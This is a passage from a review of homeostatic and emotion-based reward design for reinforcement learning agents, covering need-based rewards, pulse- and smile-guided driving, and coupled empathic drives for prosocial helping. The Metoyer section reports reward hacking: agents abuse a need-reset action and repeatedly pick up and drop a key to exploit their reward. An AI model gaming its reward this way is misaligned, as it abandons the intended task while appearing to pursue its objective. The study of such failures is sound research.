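Hull's theory had the most trouble explaining foresight. In one experiment, rats received a distinctive cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the experimenters then gave the cue without the alcohol, the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response. The agent loses a little reward when it warms up, because this moves its body away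 from its set point, but it avoids a larger loss an hour later.

Another experiment shows that relieving a need is not enough to reward an animal. Thirsty animals learned to press a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. Only the first group switched to the yellow key, although the water would have relieved the thirst of both. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the animal computes its reward by using the taste and feel of what it swallows to estimate the later effect on its body. This estimate is normally reliable. Saccharin is attractive because its taste makes the estimate wrong.

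In the model, an agent overeats, settling above its set point, when very tasty food carries a fixed bonus T on top of the reward for relieving its need. In the one-need example, a bonus of 2 points per piece raises the reward at s = 0 from −1 to +1, and the agent behaves as if its set point were 0.1 higher. A need-based reward therefore keeps consumption at the set point only if no unconditional reward is added to it.

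Some evidence supports this link between need and dopamine. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, used the theory to explain dopamine responses to salt, which vary with an animal's need for it. A review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describes a pathway in mice that carries information about fluid balance from the hypothalamus to the VTA. Mice can also learn to prefer a drink for how well it rehydrates them, not only for its taste.

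In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin limited their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them and identified social rewards as an open problem. The 2025 review gives more reason for hope, citing a hypothalamic circuit that appears to regulate social contact the way other circuits regulate food and water intake. However, an agent that seeks company is still meeting its own need, and it could do so without benefiting its companion.

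### From single choices to whole bodies

Early simulated agents chose among a few actions. Researchers have since combined the same reward with deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns the values and actions. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, by Yoshida and colleagues (2021), compared several earlier definitions of homeostatic reward on continuous movement tasks and found that the one based on the difference in D worked best.

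Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, then trained a simulated four-legged animal to forage. It had eight joints and two nutrient levels, and its enclosure held ten red and ten blue balls of food. A neural network chose the force on each joint twenty times a second, based on what the animal sensed about its posture, nutrients and the nearest food. The reward was the one in the table above, with β = 100 and food worth 0.1, minus small penalties for leaning over and using a lot of force. The animal died if either nutrient went beyond 1 or −1.

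The simulated animals got no reward for walking or for approaching food, but they learned to do both after up to 150 million time steps of practice. When the simulated body handled the two nutrients separately, they also chose food of the colour that supplied the nutrient they were short of.

The study mainly tested whether the simulated animals would balance their diets as real ones do. Biologists test this by offering an animal only food with the wrong mix of nutrients, so it must eat too much of one or too little of the other. Different species compromise differently. Yoshida and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed the simulated metabolism. In one body the nutrients were separate, in another a surplus of one could make up for a shortage of the other, and in the third, one of the nutrients did not matter. Each body produced roughly the pattern of total intake that biologists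 had described for one of these compromises.

This is good evidence that a simple need-based reward can organise complicated movement, but it does not show that the reward beats an alternative, because the animals were compared with theoretical intake curves and not with animals trained on another reward. The researchers had also designed each metabolism with one of the patterns in mind, and their statistics excluded any animal that died during the test.

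During the study's test, red and blue balls had identical contents. When these contents were mostly red nutrient, animals that were short of blue took in far too much red, apparently because they kept collecting blue balls, which had met the need in training. The reward function was correct, but the animals had learned to pursue a cue that no longer predicted relief. They could not correct the mistake because the researchers had switched off learning for the test.

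When the team weighted blue 16 times as heavily as red in D, the animals let their red nutrient drift much further from its set point. A designer who combines several needs into one number has to choose such weights, and the agent will neglect the need with less weight whenever two needs conflict.

An alternative is to give each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. According to the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, a system of this kind by Dulberg and colleagues coped better with complex environments than a single learner did. The review also describes homeostatic agents that work from camera images and one that ran in a physical robot. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), agents minimised both unmet needs and the cost of moving, and learned to stock up when resources were sparse.

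In some recent designs, an agent's needs change how it learns as well as the reward it receives. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), low energy or time pressure strengthens a penalty on wasteful behaviour and adjusts the agent's learning. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) recommends using estimates of the internal state in general for both purposes. Combining the two makes results harder to interpret, because an improvement could come from the reward, the changed learning, or both.

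### How a need differs from a shaping reward

Long before researchers based rewards on affect, designers gave agents extra rewards for progress, such as getting closer to a goal. These shaping rewards speed up learning, but a poorly designed one can change what the agent learns to do. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer gives each state any score Φ (phi) and adds γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the agent's reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor.

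If the score is −βD, so that states of greater need score lower, this safe bonus comes to β(D now − γD next). The homeostatic reward differs from it by one term:

β(D now − D next) = β(D now − γD next) − β(1 − γ)D next

The homeostatic reward is therefore a safe shaping reward plus a penalty for being in need. With β = 100 and γ = 0.99, the penalty at each step is D. The penalty sets the agent's goal, and the shaping reward gives it immediate feedback on its progress.

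If the aim is to keep a need satisfied, the formula is ordinary reward design. It is sensible, since an agent with only the penalty would learn more slowly which actions bring relief. If the agent also has another task, the penalty can change which behaviour is best, so the designer must check that the two goals are compatible.

Metoyer tested this with an agent whose main task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. Besides the task reward, the agent earned reward for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time. Metoyer trained the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated each condition with 20 different random starts.

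In one standard configuration, the agents learned the task in 11 of 20 runs from the task reward alone and in all 20 with the needs added. But needs that never returned once satisfied worked just as well. The typical agent first solved the task after about 283,000 steps with needs that stayed satisfied and about 312,000 with needs that returned, a difference well within chance. The benefit apparently came from rewarding the agent once for the key and once for the door, as a shaping reward would.

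When Metoyer tested the need for new views by itself, it did worse than an ordinary novelty bonus. Agents with the bonus solved the task in 17 of 20 runs. Agents with the need solved it in 11 when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Across four configurations, agents without the reset solved the task in 71 of 80 runs, and agents with it solved the task in 2. In a second task, agents without the reset succeeded in all 20 runs, and agents with it succeeded in none of 20.

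These agents did badly even by the standard of their own reward. They earned about 0.7, while an agent that pressed reset once or twice and then went to the goal could earn at least 1.46. An agent that failed the task could earn no more than 0.75, because the total reward from relief can never exceed the starting drive. The trained agents were not fixated on the reset button. They pressed it on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with 14% for random choice, and their behaviour as a whole stayed close to random. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. A plausible reason is that opening the door after a reset brings hardly any relief, so the agent loses the signal that would have led it to the goal.

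Subtracting 0.1 points for each press restored success in all 20 runs, whereas subtracting 0.01 points restored it in only 3. So a modest penalty was enough in this task, as long as the designer knew which action to penalize.

The agents also found an exploit when there was no reset button. When the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly. This kept one need low while the other two rose to nearly their maximum. In a similar condition, agents lost more reward from this behavior than they gained. The behavior depended on a setting that rescales the learning signal, and it did not last in the second task.

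Metoyer's environments are small, and the study used one learning algorithm. Nine of the 23 hypotheses that Metoyer registered in advance also failed, which is a reason to trust the reporting and to be careful about generalising. But the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a reward is safe from misuse once the agent can have enough of it. A limit on reward restricts what an agent can gain from an exploit, and says little about whether a learner will get stuck in one. (Several proposals for advanced AI rely on drives that can be satisfied, so this limit matters beyond toy tasks.)

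### A driver's pulse

A designer who cannot write a formula for danger or comfort might base the reward on people's bodily responses instead. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) did this with fear. When something startles or frightens a person, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in the fingertip. The pulse often weakens before an accident, as the person sees it coming, and may weaken even if no accident happens. This signal can therefore warn an agent of danger that it would miss if it learned only from crashes.

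McDuff and Kapoor had four licensed drivers steer a car through a simulated maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes each. A sensor on one finger recorded each driver's pulse. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict pulse strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the driver's view. The network predicted weak pulses, meaning high stress, near walls and in tight turns.

Next they trained a simulated car, which had no driver and no pulse. Its reward was a weighted mixture:

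reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

The weight λ (lambda) ranged from 0 to 1. In one task the car earned reward for speed, in another for distance from the start, and in a third only for reaching a goal. A crash subtracted 10 points and ended the attempt. The baseline was the same learning algorithm with λ = 1, which left out the pulse.

In all three tasks, cars with a suitable mixture learned faster than the baseline and went longer without crashing. A weight of about 0.25 on the task worked well, but with too little weight, the car learned to stay safe by hardly moving. An agent rewarded when somebody else is not in distress could also learn to do very little, since doing nothing is often an easy way to avoid causing distress.

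To test whether the network was doing more than measuring the distance to the wall, the researchers replaced its output with a simple shaping reward that rose with that distance. The car did worse than it had with the affective signal, both in reward and in time between crashes. This is one of the few direct comparisons between an affective signal and an ordinary shaping reward.

However, McDuff and Kapoor showed this advantage only in the speed task and against only one shaping formula. They believe the network had also picked up on dangers such as turning too fast, but they did not test a shaping reward that took both speed and turning into account. A better formula might match the pulse signal. The practical benefit of using the pulse is that nobody had to devise a formula, because the network learned from the drivers' physical responses.

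Oddly, most of the results come from a network trained on only one of the four drivers, the man whose pulse the networks predicted least accurately. McDuff and Kapoor say that the other drivers' networks gave similar results. If so, a signal that falls in roughly the right places may be enough for the car, even if it isn't a very accurate model of human fear.

### Smiles and excitement

A reward based on fear makes a car drive carefully but does not encourage it to explore new places, so Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) tried a positive signal in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*. They filmed the faces of five people as they explored a similar maze for about 11 minutes each, then trained a network to predict from the view ahead how likely the driver was to be smiling.

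The researchers first trained a driving network to imitate a human driver, who could choose among five steering angles. At each moment, the system added a weighted smile prediction to the network's score for each angle, and the car took the angle with the highest total. This system did not learn by reinforcement, and the researchers note that versions that did kept the car on the road for much less time. Each policy drove for about 2,000 seconds in total, restarting from a random place after every crash.

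| Policy | Average drive before a crash | Area covered per drive | Area covered per second | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 88 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |
| Imitation and predicted smile | 80 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |

The paper correctly reports that the car covered 46% more area and had 29% fewer collisions with the smile signal than with imitation alone. However, the area is an average per drive, and drives with the signal lasted 51% longer. Per second, the car covered slightly less ground than it did without the signal. It went further because it crashed less often, so the figures are weak evidence that a positive emotion makes a machine explore. The car crashed even less with the pulse signal. There were also so few crashes that the difference between 38 and 27 could be due to chance.

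Zadok and colleagues then used the pictures that each car collected to train vision systems. One system, which labelled the parts of a scene, reached the same accuracy with about half as many drives from the smile-guided car as from the imitation-only car. Since the smile-guided car's drives were longer, the saving in driving time was closer to a quarter. The study did not include a shaping reward as a baseline, so a rule such as "steer towards open space" might have given the same benefit.

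Both driving projects used people's reactions as a guide to situations, whereas *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect* (2021), by Matthew Barthet, Antonios Liapis and Georgios Yannakakis, made those reactions part of the goal. The researchers used records of an arcade game in which players had marked how aroused they felt from moment to moment. Their agents earned reward partly for playing well and partly for matching the players' arousal over the course of play. The researchers varied the balance between the two to get agents with a range of playing styles, and proposed using these agents to test games.

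An ordinary shaping reward could not replace the affective signal here, because the purpose was to reproduce the human pattern. But the agent was rewarded for resemblance, not for making anyone more or less excited, and an agent can resemble a frightened or delighted player without tending to protect or please one.

### Rewards from modelled emotions

Other researchers start from appraisal theories in psychology, which hold that an emotion arises from a few quick judgements about whether a situation is new, relevant to one's goals, controllable and pleasant. Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva turned four such judgements into numbers in *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2011). The agent computed them from its own experience, such as how often it had visited a place, and received their weighted sum as reward.

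They chose the weights by searching for the highest lifetime fitness, as Singh and colleagues had done for hunger and thirst. In several simulated foraging tasks, agents with the best weights did better than agents rewarded for fitness alone. The extra reward partly made up for what the agents could not perceive. For instance, an agent that cannot see where food will appear next may benefit from a reward for visiting places it has not seen lately.

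The emotions may not have caused that gain, because novelty and control are also standard ingredients of curiosity rewards, and a search over weights will tend to find something useful in almost any reasonable set of ingredients. In 2015 the same group addressed part of this objection by letting an evolutionary program assemble reward signals from basic quantities, with no appraisal theory to guide it. Some of the most useful signals resembled appraisals, and they also worked in environments other than those in which they had evolved.

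This is reasonable evidence that appraisals carry information a learner can use. It gives the word "emotion" a functional meaning, but it does not distinguish an emotional reward from a well-chosen shaping reward. It suggests that appraisal theory, like the drivers' pulses, is a source of good candidates for r.

None of these four judgements concerns other agents. The search kept weights that improved the agent's own fitness, so a signal that responded to a companion would have survived only if it helped the agent itself.

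### One error signal for surprise and reward

A simulated robot built by Marco Mirolli, Vieri Santucci and Gianluca Baldassarre follows the dopamine findings most closely. Their paper, *Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements driving both action acquisition and reward maximization* (2013), starts from a dispute in neuroscience. Some researchers disagree with the prediction-error account and hold that bursts of dopamine respond to any unexpected event and teach the animal which of its own actions caused it.

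Mirolli and colleagues proposed that a single error signal teaches an animal both to get reward and to recognise the effects of its actions. In their model, food and other biological rewards are permanent reinforcement, while an unexpected change in the world, such as something happening when the robot touches an object, is temporary reinforcement that fades as the robot learns to predict the change. Both add to the reward r, from which the robot computes the usual prediction error.

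The robot had to learn several skills and use them in sequence before it could obtain its reward. One version learned from the external reward alone, one from surprise alone, and one from both. When the task was complex enough, only the version that used both performed well. A robot that learns from external reward alone seldom completes the whole sequence by chance, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. A robot that learns from surprise alone is no longer rewarded for using a skill once the results become predictable.

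This experiment gives the clearest account here of why a brain-like signal might combine sources of reward. But it supports a claim about learning skills, and a designer could get a similar effect by adding a fading novelty bonus to a task score. It compared parts of the model with each other, but not with a conventional exploration method.

The distinction between permanent and temporary reinforcement also applies to helping. A robot that approached a companion only because the companion's reactions were surprising would stop approaching once it could predict them. It would keep helping only if the companion's welfare were part of its permanent reinforcement. In Mirolli and colleagues' robot, permanent reinforcement depended only on the robot's own welfare.

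## Multi-agent simulations in which another's need becomes one's own

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man added a companion's hunger to an agent's own, so that the agent could also earn reward by feeding the companion. They described a first version in a workshop paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), and a fuller one in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Agents learned to give food away only when they had this added hunger. Being able to see exactly how hungry the companion was wasn't enough.

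Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, cite this result to support their view that care can emerge in artificial agents with vulnerable bodies. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because Yoshida and Man wrote the companion's need into the reward and their agents learned only how to act on it.

### The coupled drive

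Yoshida and Man call the agent that can reach the food the possessor and the other agent the partner. The possessor's homeostatic drive is

D = D(self) + wD(partner)

The coupling weight w sets how much the partner's drive adds to the possessor's own, and Yoshida and Man used w = 0.5 throughout. As in single-agent homeostatic learning, the possessor receives a reward of β times any fall in D.

Suppose each agent's drive is s² and β = 100. The possessor is slightly hungry (s = −0.1), the partner is very hungry (s = −0.5), and a piece of food is worth 0.1. If we ignore the small energy loss both have at each step, D starts at 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.135.

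| Possessor's action | D afterwards | Reward with w = 0.5 | Reward with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats the food | 0 + 0.125 = 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes the food | 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09 | 4.5 | 0 |

Passing earns 9w, so it beats eating once w is above 1/9. This break-even weight depends on how hungry the two agents are. With w = 0.5, a possessor at −0.3 would do better to keep the food, because eating would earn 5 and passing only 4.5. At that weight, passing earns the higher immediate reward only when the partner is roughly twice as hungry as the possessor. A hungry possessor is therefore less generous, which fits evidence cited by Yoshida and colleagues that an energy shortage hinders helping in animals.

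The coupled reward also splits neatly into two parts:

β[D(self) now − D(self) next] + wβ[D(partner) now − D(partner) next]

The first part of the possessor's reward is its own ordinary homeostatic reward, and the second is w times the partner's. The possessor would learn from the same numbers if its designer called the second part a bonus for feeding the partner.

### Three small worlds

The food-sharing world imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and it stays low until it gets food. The agent that has the food chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it, and its partner can do nothing. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. The episode ends if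 either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

The grid world has five positions in a row, with the partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The possessor has to fetch a piece of food and then either eat it or carry it to the partner. Each agent's energy varies continuously around a set point of 0. An agent loses 0.003 of energy per step and gains 0.1 from a piece of food, and the episode ends if either agent's energy goes above 1 or below −1.

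In the open field, both agents can move around, collect food, eat it and give it to each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and has to wait for the other to feed it. While both agents can move, each also has a 0.05% chance per step of an accident that drops its energy straight to −0.7. An injured agent has about 300 steps before its energy falls below −1, which ends the episode for both.

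Yoshida and Man trained the agents with PPO, using small neural networks with a memory of earlier steps. In each world, they compared four conditions, with 20 runs per condition.

| Condition | Agent observes the other's energy | Other's need enters its drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In all three worlds, agents learned to help in every condition except "none" and "cognitive", where episodes stayed short. In one open-field episode, an agent collected food, returned to its immobilised companion and fed it until it could move again.

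Observation made the help better targeted. In the food-sharing world, possessors in the affective condition passed food so often that the partner was seldom low on energy, while those in the full condition were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it. In the grid, possessors in the affective condition fed the partner at many different energy levels.

This pattern arises because the partner's need affects the possessor only through the reward, which an agent uses only while it is learning. In the first two worlds, a trained affective possessor therefore receives no information about the partner's energy and follows a feeding routine that was rewarded in training. If somebody else fed the partner, the possessor would keep delivering food at the same rate. To respond to another's need from moment to moment, an agent needs cognitive empathy as well as a reward that depends on that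 need.

### Reading a partner's state from its expression

In these experiments the simulator supplied the partner's exact energy. Animals have to judge each other's condition from outward signs, so in the 2025 paper Yoshida and Man gave each agent an expression, five numbers that a small neural network computed from the agent's energy. They set this network's weights at random, froze them, and used the same network for both agents.

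While learning to act, the possessor also trained a second network, the self-decoder, to estimate its energy from the five numbers that made up its expression. It could do this because it had access to both its own energy and its own expression. Without being told what the partner's expressions meant, it then applied the decoder to them, squared the estimated energy to get the partner's drive, and added half of that to its own drive.

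The method resembles simulation theory in cognitive science, which holds that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) describes a method, inspired by the same theory, for modelling what other agents will do.

Yoshida and Man then measured how many steps both agents survived in the grid. They also tested untrained decoders and varied whether the possessor observed the partner's raw expression or the decoded energy. The table gives averages over 20 runs with 95% confidence intervals.

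| Decoder and observation | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Trained, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | same as above | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained, raw expression | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Untrained, decoded energy | 295 ± 26 | same as above | 1,182 ± 791 |

When the decoder is trained, the gap between the cognitive condition and the other two is large and clear. A partner that starts at its set point and gets no food reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so the cognitive possessors evidently gave their partners almost no food. It is less certain that observing the partner adds a benefit beyond being coupled to it, because the intervals for "affective" and "full" overlap.

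It is unclear why pairs with a coupled drive and an untrained decoder survived for well over 1,000 steps on average, since the decoder's output has no learned connection with the partner's energy. Learning to read expressions helped in the full condition, but the experiment does not show that it helped in the affective condition, where the intervals with and without training overlap.

The interval of ±795 from 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average. Some runs must have gone very well, while others probably ended about when an unfed partner would die. A random decoder's output still changes smoothly with the partner's energy, and in some runs it may happen to shrink when the partner eats, so that feeding the partner earns reward. But such a decoder should sometimes have worked in the food-sharing world too, and Yoshida and Man did not see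 this effect there. They suspect that the continuous energy scale is responsible and say the question needs more experiments.

### Why seeing the need was not enough

The failure of the cognitive condition follows almost entirely from the reward, so it is less a finding about empathy than it sounds. In the food-sharing world, Yoshida and Man worked out in advance that a possessor with only its own need should always eat. Eating guarantees that its energy will be high, whereas passing leaves a 10% chance that it will drop. Information about the partner cannot change this calculation, because the reward does not depend on the partner.

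An episode ends when either agent fails, but with a homeostatic reward this rule gives a selfish possessor near its set point no reason to help its partner. Each meal only restores the reward lost to hunger, so the possessor loses nothing when the episode ends. If agents instead earned a point for every step they survived, a possessor would lose future points by letting its partner die, and even the uncoupled agents could have learned to feed their partners. The contrast between the conditions therefore depends on the choice of a homeostatic reward.

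In the open field, a selfish agent has another possible reason to help, because it may be the next to have an accident and need rescuing. But each agent has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value. The agents could hardly have learned to rescue each other out of long-term self-interest, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about whether other agents might.

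Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that has a fragile body and plans far ahead has reason to protect others, because their survival keeps its own options open. Yoshida and Man's agents had needs and could die, but they did not help until the researchers added the coupling term. This result counts against any claim that vulnerability alone is enough to produce helping. It does not test the claim about planning far ahead, because these agents barely valued the distant future.

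Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation of an agent and its pet. The agent seeks to keep a wide variety of actions and states open to it, and it gives up some of its own freedom so that the pet can move more. It has no explicit goal of helping the pet, but it behaves this way when its representation includes the pet's states, so here too the designer has made what the agent maximises depend on the other's situation.

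Part of Yoshida and Man's result can fairly be called emergent. The possessor learned from changes in D to walk to the food, carry it across the grid and hand it over, without being programmed to do so. But its motive was built into the reward function. In their workshop paper, Yoshida and Man describe the coupling as a hypothetical term in that function and conclude that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis. A year later, Yoshida and colleagues wrote more loosely that tracking another's drives "may lead to emergent prosocial behaviors".

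### A smaller replication

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the main contrast in a controller simple enough to inspect. The controller predicts how each possible sequence of actions would affect its own internal state and picks the best one, without any learning. Sanyal also changed the rules so that the partner's death no longer ended the possessor's episode.

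In a one-step food-sharing task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. When the partner's need is not coupled to its own, the possessor eats the food and they finish at 0.79 and 0.19. With a coupling weight of 0.95, it passes the food and they finish at 0.54 and 0.44. If the controller can see the partner's energy but has no coupling, the possessor still eats the food. The coupled controller also helps in a corridor task, where it fetches food from one end and delivers it at the other on the ninth step. Both tasks are deterministic, and all 64 reruns of each condition were identical, so each condition provides only one independent result.

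The controller switched from eating to passing at a weight of about 0.91, far above the 0.11 in the worked example. This is probably mainly because Sanyal measured distress as the distance below the set point, without squaring it. A piece of food then relieves about as much distress in a mildly hungry agent as in a starving one, so the weight has to be close to 1 before passing the food scores better than eating it. A coupling weight is therefore not a fixed measure of kindness, since the same weight can make an agent generous with one formula and selfish with another.

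Whether the controller helped also depended on its surroundings. When energy was plentiful in the corridor, the controller helped at every weight Sanyal tested from 0.25 upwards. When living and moving used more energy and food provided less, it did not help at any weight up to 1.

Sanyal then disabled parts of the controller. Cutting the coupling stopped the helping, as did replacing the partner's energy with an incorrect value, but a sham change had no effect. Sanyal argues that the coupling is more than a relabelled social bonus, because the partner's distress alters the controller's internal state before it scores its options and never appears as a separate term in the score. This is a real difference in design, but the test does not show that it matters for behaviour, since cutting an ordinary bonus for feeding the partner would also stop the helping. Sanyal acknowledges that the partner's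 state could affect the score only through the coupling, and that observing the partner might still support helping in richer systems.

### Identical bodies and honest faces

Helping is easier in Yoshida and Man's worlds than it would usually be. In the grid, the possessor can take food whenever it reaches the source. A delivery and the walk back take ten steps, and its own meal takes two. Each agent needs a piece of food only about once every 33 steps, so the possessor can feed both of them with time to spare. The coupling also works wherever the possessor is and whatever it does, so the possessor cannot end the shared distress by looking away.

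The self-decoder depends on the two agents having identical bodies. Both use the same frozen network to produce expressions and have the same set point. A battery-powered robot caring for a person could not learn from its own experience what a human wince means. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) raises a similar objection to methods that feed another agent's state into one's own decision network: they assume that both agents have similar tasks, and generalise poorly when the tasks differ. In the paper's alternative, the agent still judges the other's situation by its own learned values, on the grounds that both live in the same environment.

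The partner also cannot fake its facial expression, which is a fixed function of its energy. Suppose both agents are at −0.2 in the worked example. The possessor earns 3 by eating and 1.5 by passing, so it eats. If the partner could appear to be at −0.6, passing would seem to be worth 5.5, and the possessor would hand over the food. A partner that learned from its own homeostatic reward would have an incentive to exaggerate its need when food was short, but no experiment here allowed this.

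### Partners with something to gain

In the food-sharing and grid worlds, the partner has no actions, so it cannot return or exploit a favour. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tested concern for another in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect each round. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

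Their agents predict what the other player will do and score each action by

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × other's payoff

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Like a coupling weight, it sets how much the other's outcome counts, but in this model the agent only values the other's payoff and does not share its distress. A coupling weight of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1/3, since the other's outcome then counts half as much as one's own.

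In a single round against a player who cooperates, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5(1 − λ), so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.4. Against a player who defects, cooperating scores 5λ and defecting scores 1, so the threshold falls to 0.2. Yoshida and Man's weight would fall between these thresholds, so an agent using it would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which a designer is unlikely to want.

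Albarracin and colleagues found that agents with λ = 0 did not cooperate, however well they modelled their opponents. This matches the failure of the cognitive condition, this time in a setting where the other player can respond. When both players had a high enough λ, they kept cooperating. Planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that copied the agent's last move, but slightly reduced it when the agent expected little reciprocity.

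Unequal concern led to exploitation. If one player has λ = 0.5 and the other has λ = 0, the concerned player scores 2.5 by cooperating with a defector and 1 by defecting. It therefore keeps cooperating and earns no points of its own, while the other collects 5 a round. Because its weight is fixed, it cannot withdraw its concern. A designer could make the weight fall when the other player fails to reciprocate, but such an agent might then stop helping someone who is too ill or poor to give anything back.

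## Multi-agent simulations modelled on brain circuits, neurotransmitters and moods

Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read a companion's expression with an ordinary neural network. Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has tried something similar with simulated brain circuits, and other researchers have given agents artificial dopamine, oxytocin or moods. Many of these agents help each other, but in most of the experiments the designers rewarded helping or the relief of distress. There is little evidence that the biological detail made the agents more helpful than the reward alone would have.

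### Catching another agent's pain

*Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes an agent that learns about its own pain and then responds to another agent's pain.

Feng and colleagues derive their model of pain from the free energy principle, which holds that brains work to reduce errors in their predictions. Their agent lives in a small grid world and predicts where each of its moves will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, the injury reverses its movements, so a command to go right sends it left. The failed prediction puts the agent in a pain state, and it turns from green to red, which stands in for a cry or a grimace. The experiment models pain only as on or off.

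The agent's network contains 40 emotion neurons, 50 motor neurons and 40 perception neurons. These are spiking neurons, which add up their input and fire a brief pulse when the total reaches a threshold, whereas the units of an ordinary neural network pass on continuous numbers. The designers fixed the connections between the emotion and motor neurons, reasoning that animals inherit the link between an emotion and its expression. The agent has to learn the connections from the perception neurons to the motor neurons.

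The learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, comes from neuroscience. If a perception neuron fires t milliseconds before a motor neuron, the connection between them grows by

0.25e^(−t/10)

If the input neuron fires t milliseconds after the motor neuron, the connection between them shrinks by 0.01e^(−t/10). If it fires 5 milliseconds before, the connection grows by about 0.15, while a gap of 200 milliseconds has practically no effect. The agent perceives its own change of colour about 200 milliseconds after its motor neurons start to fire, so it can learn the link only because those neurons are still firing then.

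After 100 rounds of training, the sight of red activates the motor neurons for turning red, and these activate the pain neurons. This also happens when the agent sees another agent turn red, so its pain neurons respond to the other agent's pain. Neuroscientists use the term "mirror neurons" for cells that respond both to performing an action and to seeing it. The network also develops "anti-mirror" neurons, which fire when the agent itself turns red but not when it sees another agent do so. They keep the agent from turning red in response, and Feng and colleagues regard them as a basis for telling self from other.

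The rescue task imitates an experiment in which rats learned to open a container and free a trapped companion. Agent A starts in a safe zone that contains a switch. Agent B wanders through a danger zone, collides with the object and turns red. Eventually A touches the switch by accident, which opens a passage. B leaves at once and recovers, and A's shared pain stops. A treats this relief as a reward and learns the shortest route to the switch, using a table of estimated values for each move.

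This model has no dopamine signal. A is rewarded when B's pain ends, so the reward resembles a coupled homeostatic drive with only two levels. The experiment is a very easy test of helping, because A has no other task and gives up nothing. Feng and colleagues present it as a demonstration, without a success rate or a comparison agent that lacks the empathy circuit. They never injure A during the rescue, so the task doesn't test whether A can tell its own pain from B's when both are present.

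### A dopamine signal and a competing task

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, gave the rescuer a task of its own and added simulated dopamine neurons. The neurons for negative emotion inhibit the dopamine neurons, so A's dopamine neurons fire less when A sees that B is in distress. If S is their firing rate and P the rate A expects, the model computes

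δ = S − P

dopamine reward = 30δ

and then raises P by 0.2δ. The agent's total reward is its task reward plus the dopamine reward.

Unlike in the standard formula, the prediction error here is itself a source of reward. P is a running average of recent firing, not a forecast based on the situation, so A still earns reward for a rescue it has performed many times before. But P also falls when firing drops. Suppose the dopamine neurons fire at a rate of 1 normally and 0 while B is in distress, and P has settled at 1 before the distress starts.

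| Steps of distress before the rescue | P at the rescue | Reward at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 27 |

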